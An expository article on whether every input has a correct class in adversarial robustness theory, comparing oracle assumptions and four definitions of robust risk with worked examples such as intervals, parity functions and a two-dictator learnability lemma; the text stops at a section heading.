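# Whether every input has a correct class: the labelling assumption in adversarial robustness theory

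## Adversarial examples and the label they are judged by

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. In the standard illustration, a neural network correctly classifies a photograph of a panda, but classifies it as a wombat after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the term to work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues from around 2014, though researchers had been fooling spam filters with altered e-mails since 2004.

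Researchers in adversarial robustness theory try to prove when adversarial examples exist and whether any model can be free of them. Their theorems need a standard for what counts as wrong, usually a labelling function, or oracle, that gives the correct class of an input. They often assume that this function is total, meaning that it assigns a class to every input the model could receive. That includes blank frames and television static, which do not seem to have a correct class. Whether the assumption does any harm depends on which part of the theory relies on it.

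### Classifiers, distributions and error

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. The inputs it can take make up its input space, which for an image classifier includes far more than what people would ordinarily call images. CIFAR-10, a dataset long used in research, consists of colour images 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, and any such list is a point in the input space. There are 256³⁰⁷² such lists, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 labelled images in ten classes, including airplane, frog and truck.

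Those 60,000 images are not a representative sample of anything so large. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), student labellers each received a class, looked through pictures search engines had returned for it, and rejected whatever did not belong. Their instructions, quoted in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), stated that "false positives are worse than false negatives" and that they should reject a picture with two roughly equally prominent objects. The resulting dataset has almost no wrong labels, but the labellers had already removed the images whose class was in doubt.

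Statistical learning theory treats such a dataset as a set of independent draws from a data distribution, which is a probability distribution over pairs of an input and its class. The support of the distribution is the part of the input space where its probability lies, and an input outside that part is an off-support input. A classifier's error is the probability that it returns the wrong class for a new draw. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) "posit" this distribution, since nobody can write it down. They repeated the CIFAR-10 collection procedure as faithfully as they could and gathered about 2,000 new images. Standard networks that scored about 93% on the old test set scored about 85% on the new one, so the repeated procedure seems to have produced a slightly different distribution.

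A Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error because it picks the most probable class at each input in the distribution's support. It is "in general not unique", as *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes. One reason is that error depends only on inputs the distribution produces, so two classifiers can disagree about every input outside the support and both be optimal.

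### What "misclassified" takes for granted

Calling an alteration small requires a measure of distance between images. Serban and colleagues list three commonly used norms. The 0-norm counts the coordinates that changed, the 2-norm is Euclidean distance, and the infinity-norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Adding 8 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image is a change of 8 in the infinity-norm and about 443 in the 2-norm. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 is a change of 255 in both. Given a norm, the ball of radius r around an input x is the set of inputs within distance r of x, and r is the adversary's budget.

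An adversarial example for x is then, roughly, an input x′ in that ball that the classifier gets wrong although it got x right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes perturbed inputs that lead a model to output "an incorrect answer with high confidence". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found no consistent definition in the literature and defined adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker designs "to cause the model to make a mistake".

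"Incorrect", "mistake" and "misclassified" all presuppose a correct class for x′. But nobody has labelled x′; the attacker has only just made it.

The formula that attackers actually solve leaves the correct class out. In the version that Serban and colleagues give, the attacker looks for the smallest change to x that makes the classifier return a different class, so only the classifier's own two answers appear. To get from "the answer changed" to "the answer is wrong", one has to add that x′ still belongs to the class of x. (Theorists have made the addition in more than one way, which is how the field came to have competing definitions of robust risk.)

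With an infinity-norm budget of 8, each coordinate can take 17 values, so the ball around a CIFAR image with no very dark or very bright values contains 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. All of them receive the label that one student chose for the image at the centre.

Learning theorists use a weaker oracle, which is easy to confuse with the one in robustness theory. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), each call returns an input drawn from the data distribution together with a label the learner can trust. The learner does not choose the input. One can approximate this oracle by collecting inputs with a search engine and having students label them. A robustness theorem, however, may need the correct class of x′, an input the distribution may never produce.

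### The oracle of Wang, Gao and Qi

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, include an oracle in their definition. The oracle is a decision process that generates the true labels for a particular task, with finite knowledge and without noise. For images, it is usually a group of human annotators. They write it as f₂: X → Y, where X is the input space and Y is the set of classes. For CIFAR-10, they give X as all lists of 3,072 values from 0 to 255 and Y as the numbers 1 to 10. The function f₂ is therefore total, meaning it assigns a class to every input, so even an image of static must be labelled as an airplane, a frog or one of the other eight classes. This requirement follows from the notation and fits poorly with the oracle's "finite knowledge".

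The oracle first uses a function g₂ to turn the image into features, then a simple rule c₂ to assign a class based on those features. Wang and colleagues base this model on neuroscience, where the visual system re-represents an image in successive brain areas before making a comparatively simple decision. Distance in the feature space, d₂, can be very different from distance in pixels. An annotator deciding whether a handwritten digit is a zero ignores the background, so two images that differ only in background pixels can be far apart in pixel distance while d₂ between them is 0.

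With f₁ for the trained classifier, x′ is an adversarial example for x when three conditions hold:

- f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′): the classifier's answer changes;
- d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂: the two inputs are close for the oracle, δ₂ being a small constant;
- f₂(x) = f₂(x′): the correct class stays the same.

These conditions do not require the classifier to be right about x. But if the two inputs have the same correct class and the classifier gives them different answers, at least one answer is wrong. That conclusion depends on the third condition, that the correct class is the same.

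Wang and colleagues call a classifier strong-robust if such pairs have almost no probability. They argue that, for ordinary classifiers, this holds exactly when any two inputs that are close for the oracle are also close in the classifier's own features. If so, one superfluous feature is enough to make even an accurate classifier lose its robustness. For example, a spammer can add words in a font too tiny for a human reader to notice, but the filter still counts them. "Exactly when" is too strong, because a classifier that always outputs "class 1", their own example of a robust but useless model, is robust whatever features it computes.

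Most attack papers drop the third condition and replace d₂ with a norm on the raw pixels. Wang and colleagues' more lasting point is that dropping the condition assumes the oracle f₂ is continuous almost everywhere. By this they mean that almost every input has some radius around it within which all inputs have the same class. They say that two inputs closer than δ₂ then share a class with probability 1, so the third condition follows from the second. Anyone who searches a norm ball for a changed answer and reports it as an error therefore assumes that every input in the ball has a correct class, and that this class is the same throughout the ball.

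That derivation is shaky because continuity gives each input its own radius, which may shrink towards zero near the border between two classes, whereas an attacker uses one budget r for every input. If the oracle is total, meaning that it assigns a class to every input, no single radius can work for all of them. For example, a CIFAR photograph of a cat can be turned into one of a truck in at most 255 steps, none of which changes any coordinate by more than one grey level. If no step changed the correct class, the correct class of the truck photograph would be "cat". So either some tiny step does change the correct class, or some of the images along the way have no class.

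The phrase "almost everywhere" does not help, because it permits exceptions of probability zero. Under the data distribution, all the off-support inputs together have probability zero, and those are mostly what an attacker makes. (On the CIFAR grid, continuity in a pixel norm is no restriction at all, since a ball smaller than one grey level contains only its own centre. Wang and colleagues say that their assumption requires an infinite input space, although the one they list for CIFAR-10 is finite.)

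A lemma in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) suggests why nobody replaces the pixel norm with a distance that respects the oracle. If a distance puts every image of x's class nearer to x than any image of another class, then one can classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled image per class and giving the new image the label of the nearest one. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The lemma's condition on the distance is stronger than the one Wang and colleagues place on d₂, but the difficulty is of the same kind, whereas a pixel norm can at least be computed.

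### Running the file and looking at the picture

For some tasks the oracle is a machine. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans on PDF files that carry malware. Xu and colleagues altered malicious files by genetic programming, a search that mutates candidates and keeps the promising ones, until a trained detector passed them as benign. To check that each altered file still did its damage, they used Cuckoo, a system that opens a file inside a virtual machine and records what it does, including network calls. They then compared this record with the original file's. The search succeeded every time against both detectors they tried. Those detectors relied partly on superficial features, such as a long comment section, that have nothing to do with whether a file is malicious.

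A total labelling function, which assigns a class to every input, is plausible for malware. Researchers can label a PDF x′ by running it in the Cuckoo sandbox, so the label doesn't depend on its resemblance to x. Cuckoo is slow and resource-intensive, which is why they train detectors. The two classes also cover almost every input. A file of random bytes that no PDF reader can open does no harm, so "benign" fits it well enough.

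An image, unlike a program, cannot be run to determine its class. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list the constraints an attacker might face. Malware must keep its intended function, and human perception may not matter, whereas a picture of a particular person must still clearly be that person. Only people looking at the picture can judge whether it is. If viewers cannot tell what an image shows, there is no other way to determine its label, and the ten CIFAR classes include no default like "benign" for images that fit none of the others.

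### Four images

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use the simple example of a classifier that must tell pandas from wombats. The first three images below are theirs, and the fourth is added here to complement them.

1. A photograph of a panda. It lies in the support, and its class is evident.
2. The same photograph with faint noise added. It is off-support, since it is no longer a photograph, and its class is just as evident: anyone would say panda.
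3. Pure noise. It is off-support and shows neither animal.
4. A blank frame, every pixel the same grey. It shows neither animal either.

Theorists want labels beyond the support because, without one for the second image, the attack on the panda would not count as an error. The third and fourth images are meaningless inputs, which show no instance of any class. Whether an input is meaningless depends on the list of classes. Eykholt and Prakash point out in *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering* (2018) that a sharp picture of a dog has no correct label if the only classes are "stop sign" and "cup". Some authors give meaningless inputs an extra value of the labelling function, while *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) restricts the oracle's domain to inputs with a recognisable class.

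A blank mid-grey frame is within 128 grey levels of every image in the infinity-norm. Budgets in practice are much smaller, but an adversary with a budget of 128 could turn any picture of a panda or a wombat into the same grey rectangle.

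## Four definitions of robust risk and the labels each one needs

When an attacker moves an input x to x′, whether the classifier's answer at x′ is an error depends on what that answer is compared with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three options in the literature: the correct class of x′, the correct class of x, and the classifier's own answer at x. Each gives a different robust risk, which is the probability that a random input from the data distribution has a successful attack within the budget. A fourth definition, based on an idea from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, uses the correct class of x′ but ignores every x′ outside the support of the data distribution.

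### The formulas

In the formulas, h is the classifier, c is the labelling function, S is the support and Bᵣ(x) is the ball of radius r around x. The probabilities are over a random x from the data distribution.

- Error-region risk: Pr[ some x′ in Bᵣ(x) has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]
- Corrupted-instance risk: Pr[ some x′ in Bᵣ(x) has h(x′) ≠ c(x) ]
- Prediction-change risk: Pr[ some x′ in Bᵣ(x) has h(x′) ≠ h(x) ]
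- On-support risk: Pr[ some x′ in both Bᵣ(x) and S has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

With a budget of 0 the ball contains only x. Prediction-change risk is then 0, and the other three equal the classifier's ordinary error.

Error-region risk needs a correct class at every input within distance r of the support. For small r, these inputs are only part of the input space, although Diochnos and colleagues, like most theorists, define c on all of it. A labelled dataset gives classes only for the inputs it contains. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, point to membership queries, in which the learner picks any input and an oracle returns its class. The sandbox that runs malware could answer such queries, but a person would have to answer them for photographs. Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a risk is separate from computing it. They also mention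 altered images so confusing that a person might well answer "I do not know", and learning theorists have studied oracles that may give that answer. But the formula for error-region risk doesn't allow it, because c(x′) must be a class.

Corrupted-instance risk needs only the label that came with x. It is named for the classifier's task, which is to recover the original's class from a corrupted copy. Gourdeau (2023) notes in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that this definition does not require a labelling function, since one can draw a pair (x, y) from the data distribution and replace c(x) with y in the formula.

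Prediction-change risk needs no labels, so anyone with the classifier and some unlabelled inputs can estimate it. However, a constant classifier, Wang and colleagues' example of a robust but useless model, has a risk of 0. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, postulate that a constant classifier is maximally robust, because they want robustness to be a separate property from accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) sets this definition aside because a constant classifier would count as robust even though its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes, or 10% on CIFAR-10.

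On-support risk needs a label at x′ only when x′ lies in the support of the data distribution. Stutz and colleagues define the correct class of x′ as the one with the highest probability given x′. That conditional probability is undefined where the distribution puts no mass, so a frame of static, for example, needs no label. Their definition is a little narrower than the formula above, because they also require x′ to keep the class of x. They treat the support as a manifold, a surface of much lower dimension than the input space, and measure the attacker's budget along that surface rather than in pixels.

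But nobody knows the conditional probabilities for real photographs, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. An encoder turns an image into a short code, the attacker changes each number by at most 0.3, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Whatever the decoder for the digit 5 produces counts as a 5. In practice, then, the generative models supply the labels, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the generated images do not always lie on the true manifold.

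### An example with an empty gap

Suppose the inputs are numbers on a line. The data are uniform on two intervals, [−2, −1] with class 0 and [1, 2] with class 1, so no data fall between −1 and 1. The intervals have a total length of 2, so a stretch of length 0.3 inside them has probability 0.15. The classifier outputs 1 for inputs of 0.8 or more and 0 for inputs below 0.8, so it is correct on all the data. The perturbation budget is r = 0.5.

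Corrupted-instance risk is 0.15. An attack on a class 1 input x succeeds if it moves x below 0.8, which requires x − 0.5 < 0.8, or x < 1.3. The vulnerable inputs are those from 1 to 1.3, which have probability 0.15. Attacks on class 0 inputs reach at most −0.5, where the classifier still outputs 0. Prediction-change risk is also 0.15, because h(x) and c(x) agree at every data point, so comparing with either gives the same result. On-support risk is 0 because the classifier makes no mistakes in the support.

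We cannot yet calculate error-region risk, because the problem does not give the correct classes in the gap. If the correct class changes from 0 to 1 at some true boundary t, the classifier is wrong between t and 0.8. An input x then counts towards the risk if the attacker can move x into that interval.

| True boundary t | Where the classifier is wrong | Vulnerable x | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
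| 0.8 | nowhere | none | 0 |
| 0 | from 0 to 0.8 | 1 to 1.3 | 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 |
| 1 | from 0.8 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 |
| −0.8 | from −0.8 to 0.8 | 1 to 1.3 and −1.3 to −1 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.30 |

When the boundary is at 1, the mistakes are right next to the data, so an attacker starting anywhere below 1.5 can reach one. When it is at −0.8, the mistakes extend far enough left that class 0 inputs are vulnerable too, because an attacker starting at −1.3 can just reach −0.8.

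The classifier, the data distribution and the budget are the same in all four rows. The four true functions also agree on every input the distribution can produce, so no one could determine from any amount of data which row applies. The risk depends entirely on labels at points where no data fall. A small error in t can also cause a much larger error in the risk. If the true boundary is at 0.79 instead of 0.8, the classifier is wrong only on an interval of length 0.01, but a perturbation within the budget can move every x below 1.3 into that interval, so the risk rises from 0 to 0.15.

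If the inputs in the gap have no class, one option is not to count them, which gives the on-support risk of 0. Another is to let c take an extra value, "no class", in the gap. A classifier that can only answer 0 or 1 is then wrong throughout the gap, so every x within 0.5 of the gap is vulnerable. Half of all the data lies that close, so the risk is 0.50. Any other two-class classifier would also have a risk of at least 0.50.

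On-support risk can be much larger than ordinary error. Suppose a classifier for the two intervals is wrong only between 1.49 and 1.51. Its error is 0.01, but its on-support risk is 0.50, because every input of class 1 lies within 0.5 of that stretch. Stutz and colleagues come close to equating the two quantities when they write that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", and their experiments do support a connection. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, including a synthetic set of letters in 1,000 typefaces for which they knew the manifold exactly. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed.

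### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions that together make error-region, corrupted-instance and prediction-change risk equal. Initial correctness means that h(x) = c(x) for the inputs the distribution produces. "Truth proximity" means that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ the attacker can reach from x. Truth proximity alone makes error-region risk equal to corrupted-instance risk, because c(x) can then replace c(x′) in the formula. Initial correctness alone makes corrupted-instance risk equal to prediction-change risk. In the interval example, initial correctness always holds, and truth proximity holds when the true boundary lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is why the row with t = 0 gives 0.15 again.

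Initial correctness is the less troublesome of the two because violating it has a limited effect. If the classifier's answer changes somewhere in the ball, at least one of its answers there differs from c(x), so corrupted-instance risk is never below prediction-change risk. It is also never above prediction-change risk plus ordinary error, an upper bound that *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) uses. For example, a classifier with 5% error and a prediction-change risk of 10% has a corrupted-instance risk between 10% and 15%.

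Tibo and colleagues prove a similar result for random perturbations, which requires truth proximity to hold only approximately. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate, a random perturbation changes its output 3% of the time, and the perturbation changes the correct class 1% of the time. Then the classifier is at least 91% accurate on the perturbed inputs. A low average rate of class changes does not help in this way against an attacker who searches the whole ball, because a single x′ with a different correct class breaks truth proximity at x.

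In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) assume that every input has a unique correct class and that truth proximity almost always holds, meaning that small perturbations leave this class unchanged. The three definitions therefore "tend to be nearly equivalent" for accurate classifiers. Gourdeau thinks that the required separation generally holds for CIFAR-10, where boats look nothing like dogs, but not for handwritten digits, where a 3 can easily become an 8.

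There is also some evidence against truth proximity at a commonly used budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Human observers overwhelmingly identified an altered picture of a house as a road, and consistently identified an altered picture of the sea as a mountain. A lecture audience shown such attacks had only a limited set of classes to choose from, so this is weak evidence about what people would say unprompted. Still, it suggests that a small budget may not guarantee truth proximity.

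Truth proximity also assumes that x′ has a correct class, so anyone who interprets corrupted-instance risk as the rate at which attackers cause errors is again assuming that the missing labels exist.

The definitions can disagree badly even when every input has an undisputed class. Diochnos and colleagues show this with monotone conjunctions, functions on bit strings that answer 1 exactly when all the bits in some fixed set are 1. The data are uniform over all strings, so there are no off-support inputs, and distance is the number of bits that differ. Suppose the true function depends on 10 bits, and the learned one depends on those 10 and 90 others. In a random string, about 50 of the 100 bits are 0, and an attacker has to flip all of them before the learned function answers 1. The learned function therefore looks extremely robust when judged by changes in its prediction. But about five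 flips are enough to set the 10 relevant bits to 1, which makes the correct answer 1 while the learned function still answers 0.

In general, Diochnos and colleagues prove that if the learned function depends on k bits, the average distance to a changed prediction is k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. The average distance to an actual error is at most one more than the number of bits in the shorter of the two functions, or 11 here. Nor did they have to look hard for overlong conjunctions, because a standard textbook algorithm, FIND-S, learns them for a large set of true functions. (An input whose correct class has changed while the classifier's answer has not is an invariance example.)

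### Exact or constant in the ball

Gourdeau and colleagues call error-region risk "exact in the ball" because the classifier must match the true function throughout the ball. They call corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" because the classifier must give the same correct answer throughout the ball. They present arguments for both and prefer the exact version.

Constant-in-the-ball risk is attractive in practice because evaluating it at x requires only the classifier and the label of x. One still has to search the ball for a bad x′, which may be very hard, but the search requires no more labels. However, the true function itself can have a high risk under this definition.

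Parity functions are the extreme case. For a string x of n bits and a fixed, nonempty set I of positions, the correct class c(x) is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd and 0 if it is even. The check bits that detect errors in data transmission work this way. Flipping any one bit in I changes the correct class, so from every x, an attacker with a budget of 1 can reach an x′ with c(x′) ≠ c(x). If the classifier h is the true function c, then h(x′) ≠ c(x) as well, so the constant-in-the-ball risk is 1 at every budget of at least 1, whatever the data distribution. The exact-in-the-ball risk is 0 at every budget, because h(x′) = c(x′) everywhere.

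Gourdeau points out that if the data are uniform, a function that always answers 0 has a constant-in-the-ball risk of only 1/2, because it is wrong about half of the strings and never changes its answer. A learner that minimised this risk would therefore prefer that function to the true one. The same problem arises for functions other than parity. For a monotone conjunction of k bits, the true function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of (k + 1)/2ᵏ at a budget of 1, while the function that always answers 0 has a risk of 1/2ᵏ. With k = 3, these risks are 0.5 and 0.125.

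The two risks can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. If we move the true boundary in the interval example to 0.8, the classifier that switches at 0.8 is the true function. It has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0 and a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0.15. A classifier that switches at 0 has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0.15 and a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0.

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version of robust risk because they want the adversary's power to come from finding inputs where the classifier and the true function differ. However, this version can't be computed from a sample alone, because it also requires labels for inputs that nobody has collected.

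Parity is a rather favourable case for their argument. The correct class of every string can be found by counting, so the exact version has all the labels it needs, and the correct class changes as often as possible. Photographs with a small budget are nearly the opposite case, because the class of x′ seldom differs from that of x and labels for the whole ball cannot be obtained. Gourdeau accordingly says in a later thesis that the choice should depend on the learning problem. The parity example shows that constant-in-the-ball risk is the wrong measure when correct classes change within the budget. It is not an argument against using that risk when the classes stay the same, and it does not help with inputs that have no class.

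The difference is easiest to see when the budget r is so large that the ball around any x covers the whole input space. Suppose there are two classes. A classifier that uses both answers then has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, because the attacker can always find an input that gets the wrong one. The best classifier is a constant function that always gives the more common class. Exact-in-the-ball risk is 1 if the classifier is wrong about even one input, so only the true function has a risk below 1. Learning theorists call this exact learning. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 255 grey levels, it would require the correct class for every point of the input space, including images of static. On-support risk at the same budget requires the classifier to be right everywhere on the support, but not outside it.

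Some theorists have tried to combine the two versions. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), a perturbation does not count as adversarial if it changes the label given by a reference classifier. With the true function as the reference, the parity function is no longer classed as vulnerable. But for the intervals with a true boundary at 1, the risk falls from 0.25 to 0. The attacker can still reach inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but these don't count because their correct class differs from that of the original input. This definition needs labels at both x and x′.

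*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* replaces the fixed budget with one that adapts to each input. The classifier has to be constant around x only as far as a particular Bayes classifier is, so this Bayes classifier incurs no penalty beyond its ordinary error. One cannot estimate the loss directly from a sample, because it depends on the Bayes classifier, which is unknown.

The choice of definition also affects the claim that accuracy and robustness conflict. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a synthetic distribution on which no classifier can have both. Stutz and colleagues object that the adversary in this construction may change the true class of the input. If so, at least part of the conflict comes from penalising a classifier for changing its prediction when the true class changes, and the result may not apply to photographs.

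### Definitions in use in 2025 and 2026

Corrupted-instance risk remains the usual choice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which a network predicts the original image's correct class everywhere in the ball, which is one minus the corrupted-instance risk. It estimates this share with AutoAttack, the collection of attacks used by the public leaderboard RobustBench. The estimate is an upper bound because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails. In statistical theory, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) likewise assigns a loss of 1 whenever an attacker can perturb a point so that the classifier puts it in the opposite class.

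Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) use two standards in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if the classifier is wrong about x′ and x′ has the same true class as x. Robust accuracy, however, ignores the true class of x′ and compares every answer with the class of x. They acknowledge that it measures "stability rather than correctness". In their example, a photograph of a rose hip undergoes four changes of equal size in the infinity-norm. Noise, motion blur and altered saturation leave it a rose hip, but the fourth change turns it into something else. A classifier that answers "rose hip" throughout a ball large enough to include all four images must get the fourth one wrong.

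Lange and colleagues work mainly with prediction-change risk, which they call "boundary volume", and use it to derive a guarantee for corrupted-instance risk. They assume Gaussian data, which can fall anywhere in the input space, so they avoid the problem of off-support inputs.

Whether robust learning is possible without assumptions about the data distribution can depend on the definition of risk. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use corrupted-instance risk and prove that such learning is possible for every class of functions with finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how rich a class is). Up to a constant factor, the learner needs no more examples than in ordinary learning. Gourdeau and colleagues used error-region risk and proved that such learning is impossible for all but trivial classes, even if the attacker can change only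 one bit, because the learner may be unable to tell from a sample which of two candidate functions is the true one.

These theorems are compatible because they guarantee different things. Hanneke and Shaeiri guarantee a classifier whose risk is close to the lowest in the class. For the class of all parity functions, including the two constant functions given by an empty I, the lowest corrupted-instance risk under uniform data and a budget of 1 is 1/2, and only the constant functions achieve it. A learner that returns a constant function therefore meets the guarantee, while one that returns the true parity function, which has a risk of 1, does not.

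## Why data leave the labels outside the distribution open

In the interval example, four true boundaries fitted the data equally well, and more data would not have helped. Any distribution that leaves part of the input space empty has this problem because of how probability theory defines the probability of a class given an input.

### Conditional probability off the support

For a finite input space, the probability of class 1 given x is defined as the probability of drawing x together with class 1, divided by the probability of drawing x. If the distribution never produces x, both probabilities are zero and the fraction is undefined.

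With continuous inputs, a single x usually has probability zero even inside the support, so the definition uses sets of inputs instead. Write ρ for the distribution of inputs. The conditional probability of class 1 is any function η that satisfies

∫_A η(x) dρ(x) = Pr[ x lies in A and has class 1 ]

for every set A. If someone changes η on a set of probability zero, none of these integrals changes, so the new function satisfies the definition equally well. Mathematicians therefore say that the definition determines η "almost everywhere". The off-support inputs together have probability zero, so η can take any values there.

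Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, describe the consequence for Bayes classifiers with two classes. A Bayes classifier weights each class's density at x by how common the class is, then picks the class with the larger result. If the results are equal, either class is optimal. The maximal Bayes classifier outputs 1 at every tie, and the minimal one outputs 0. Both densities are zero outside the support, so every input there is a tie. If there are no ties in the support, the two classifiers agree on every input in it and disagree on every input outside it.

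Morris and Murray note that the Bayes classifier is unique up to a set of zero volume if the density is positive everywhere and ties are negligible. But an adversary can use even a set of zero volume. Suppose a classifier differs from the labelling function at exactly the points whose coordinates are all rational. Its error is 0, but its error-region risk is 1 because every ball of positive radius contains such a point. Requiring smooth class boundaries would rule this out, but no finite sample can confirm that assumption about the labels.

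### The two-target lemma

Gourdeau and colleagues use the same freedom to prove a limit on what any learner can achieve. Their inputs are strings of n bits, and the adversary may flip one bit. The functions to be learned are "dictators", each of which returns one of the bits. Let c₁ return the first bit and c₂ the second. In the data distribution, the first two bits are always equal, and the remaining bits are independent fair coin flips.

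1. *No sample separates the targets.* Every string in the data starts with 00 or 11, so c₁ and c₂ give it the same label. A sample of any size looks the same whichever of them is the true function.
2. *One flipped bit does.* Flipping the first bit of a string that starts with 00 gives one that starts with 10, where c₁ answers 1 and c₂ answers 0. The same flip works on strings that start with 11. Write R(h, c) for the error-region risk of h when c is the labelling function. Since the adversary can reach a disagreement from every string in the data, R(c₁, c₂) = 1.
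3. *A classifier cannot agree with both.* If c₁ and c₂ disagree at x′, then any classifier h differs from one of them at x′. So every x that counts towards R(c₁, c₂) also counts towards R(h, c₁) or R(h, c₂), and R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂) ≥ 1.
4. *The learner has to guess.* Choose the target by a fair coin toss and give the learner a labelled sample. The sample does not depend on the toss, so neither does the classifier h that the learner returns. Its expected risk is the average of R(h, c₁) and R(h, c₂), which is at least 1/2.

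For at least one of the two targets, then, the learner's expected robust risk is 1/2 or more, however much computing power or data it has. A learner that always returns c₁ has a risk of 0 if the target is c₁ and 1 if it is c₂, so its risk averaged over the two targets is exactly 1/2. A compromise that answers 1 if either of the first two bits is 1 does worse. It is wrong about strings that start with 01 under c₁, and about strings that start with 10 under c₂. The adversary can reach both kinds from any string in the data, so the risk is 1 under either target.

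This problem is easy by the ordinary standard, because both c₁ and c₂ have an error of 0, whichever is the target. Their on-support risk is also 0, because they disagree only outside the support.

The same paper also proves a much more general theorem, that a class of functions is efficiently robustly learnable under every distribution if and only if it is trivial. "Efficiently" means that the number of examples grows at most polynomially with n and with the accuracy and confidence demanded, with no limit on computation. A class is trivial if, for each n, it contains at most two functions and these differ on every input. One such class consists of the parity of all n bits and its negation, and a single labelled example is enough to tell which of them is the target. The class of the two dictators is not trivial, because they agree on half of all strings.

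The learner in this theorem sees only random examples. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) gives it more powerful oracles and obtains the first distribution-free algorithms for this kind of risk. With a local membership query, the learner asks for the label of a point near a training example. With a local equivalence query, it asks whether its hypothesis agrees with the true function throughout the neighbourhood of a training example. In the two-dictator problem, asking for the label of one string that starts with 10 is enough to identify the target. That string is off-support, so the oracle supplies the information that the data lacked. The oracle can always answer such a query about a dictator, because a dictator is defined on every bit string.

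### A ground truth with three values

In Petersen and Zech's textbook, the ground truth g labels every input −1, 0 or 1. In their example, 1 means panda, −1 means wombat, and 0 is the nonrelevant class, for inputs that are neither. On the support of the data distribution, g gives the more probable of the two real classes. Elsewhere, it represents how a person would classify the input. The panda photograph therefore gets 1 with or without the faint noise, and pure noise gets 0. The trained classifier h can output only −1 or 1.

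An input x′ is an adversarial example for x, with perturbation δ, if

- the distance between x and x′ is less than δ;
- g(x)g(x′) > 0;
- h(x) = g(x) and h(x′) ≠ g(x′).

The product in the second condition is −1 if the true class has changed and 0 if either input is nonrelevant, so requiring it to be positive excludes both cases. Static is nonrelevant, so no output of h on it counts as an adversarial error.

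This differs from adding "no class" to the possible labels and scoring the classifier as before. In the interval example, adding that label put the risk at 0.50, but if everything outside the two intervals is nonrelevant in Petersen and Zech's sense, the same classifier has no adversarial examples.

A distribution is said to exhaust the domain if every input is either in its support or nonrelevant. Whether adversarial examples can exist then depends on two things, assuming that no input in the support has a tie between the classes.

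| | Distribution exhausts the domain | Some off-support inputs have a real class |
|---|---|---|
| h is a Bayes classifier | no adversarial examples | possible, but only off the support |
| h is not a Bayes classifier | possible in the support, but not guaranteed | possible in the support and off it |

The top left cell follows from the definitions. An adversarial x′ must have a real class, so if the distribution covers the whole domain, x′ lies in its support. A Bayes classifier agrees with g there.

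The bottom left cell is less obvious, because a classifier can make mistakes without having adversarial examples. Suppose class 1 data lie on [1, 2] and [10, 11], class −1 data lie on [−2, −1], and all other numbers are nonrelevant. A classifier that is wrong on all of [10, 11] and right on the rest of the support is poor, but an adversary who can move inputs by up to 0.5 cannot turn a correctly classified input into a misclassified one.

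Photographs belong in the right-hand column because even a classifier with the lowest possible error might misclassify images like the noisy panda.

### A perfectly accurate classifier with adversarial examples everywhere

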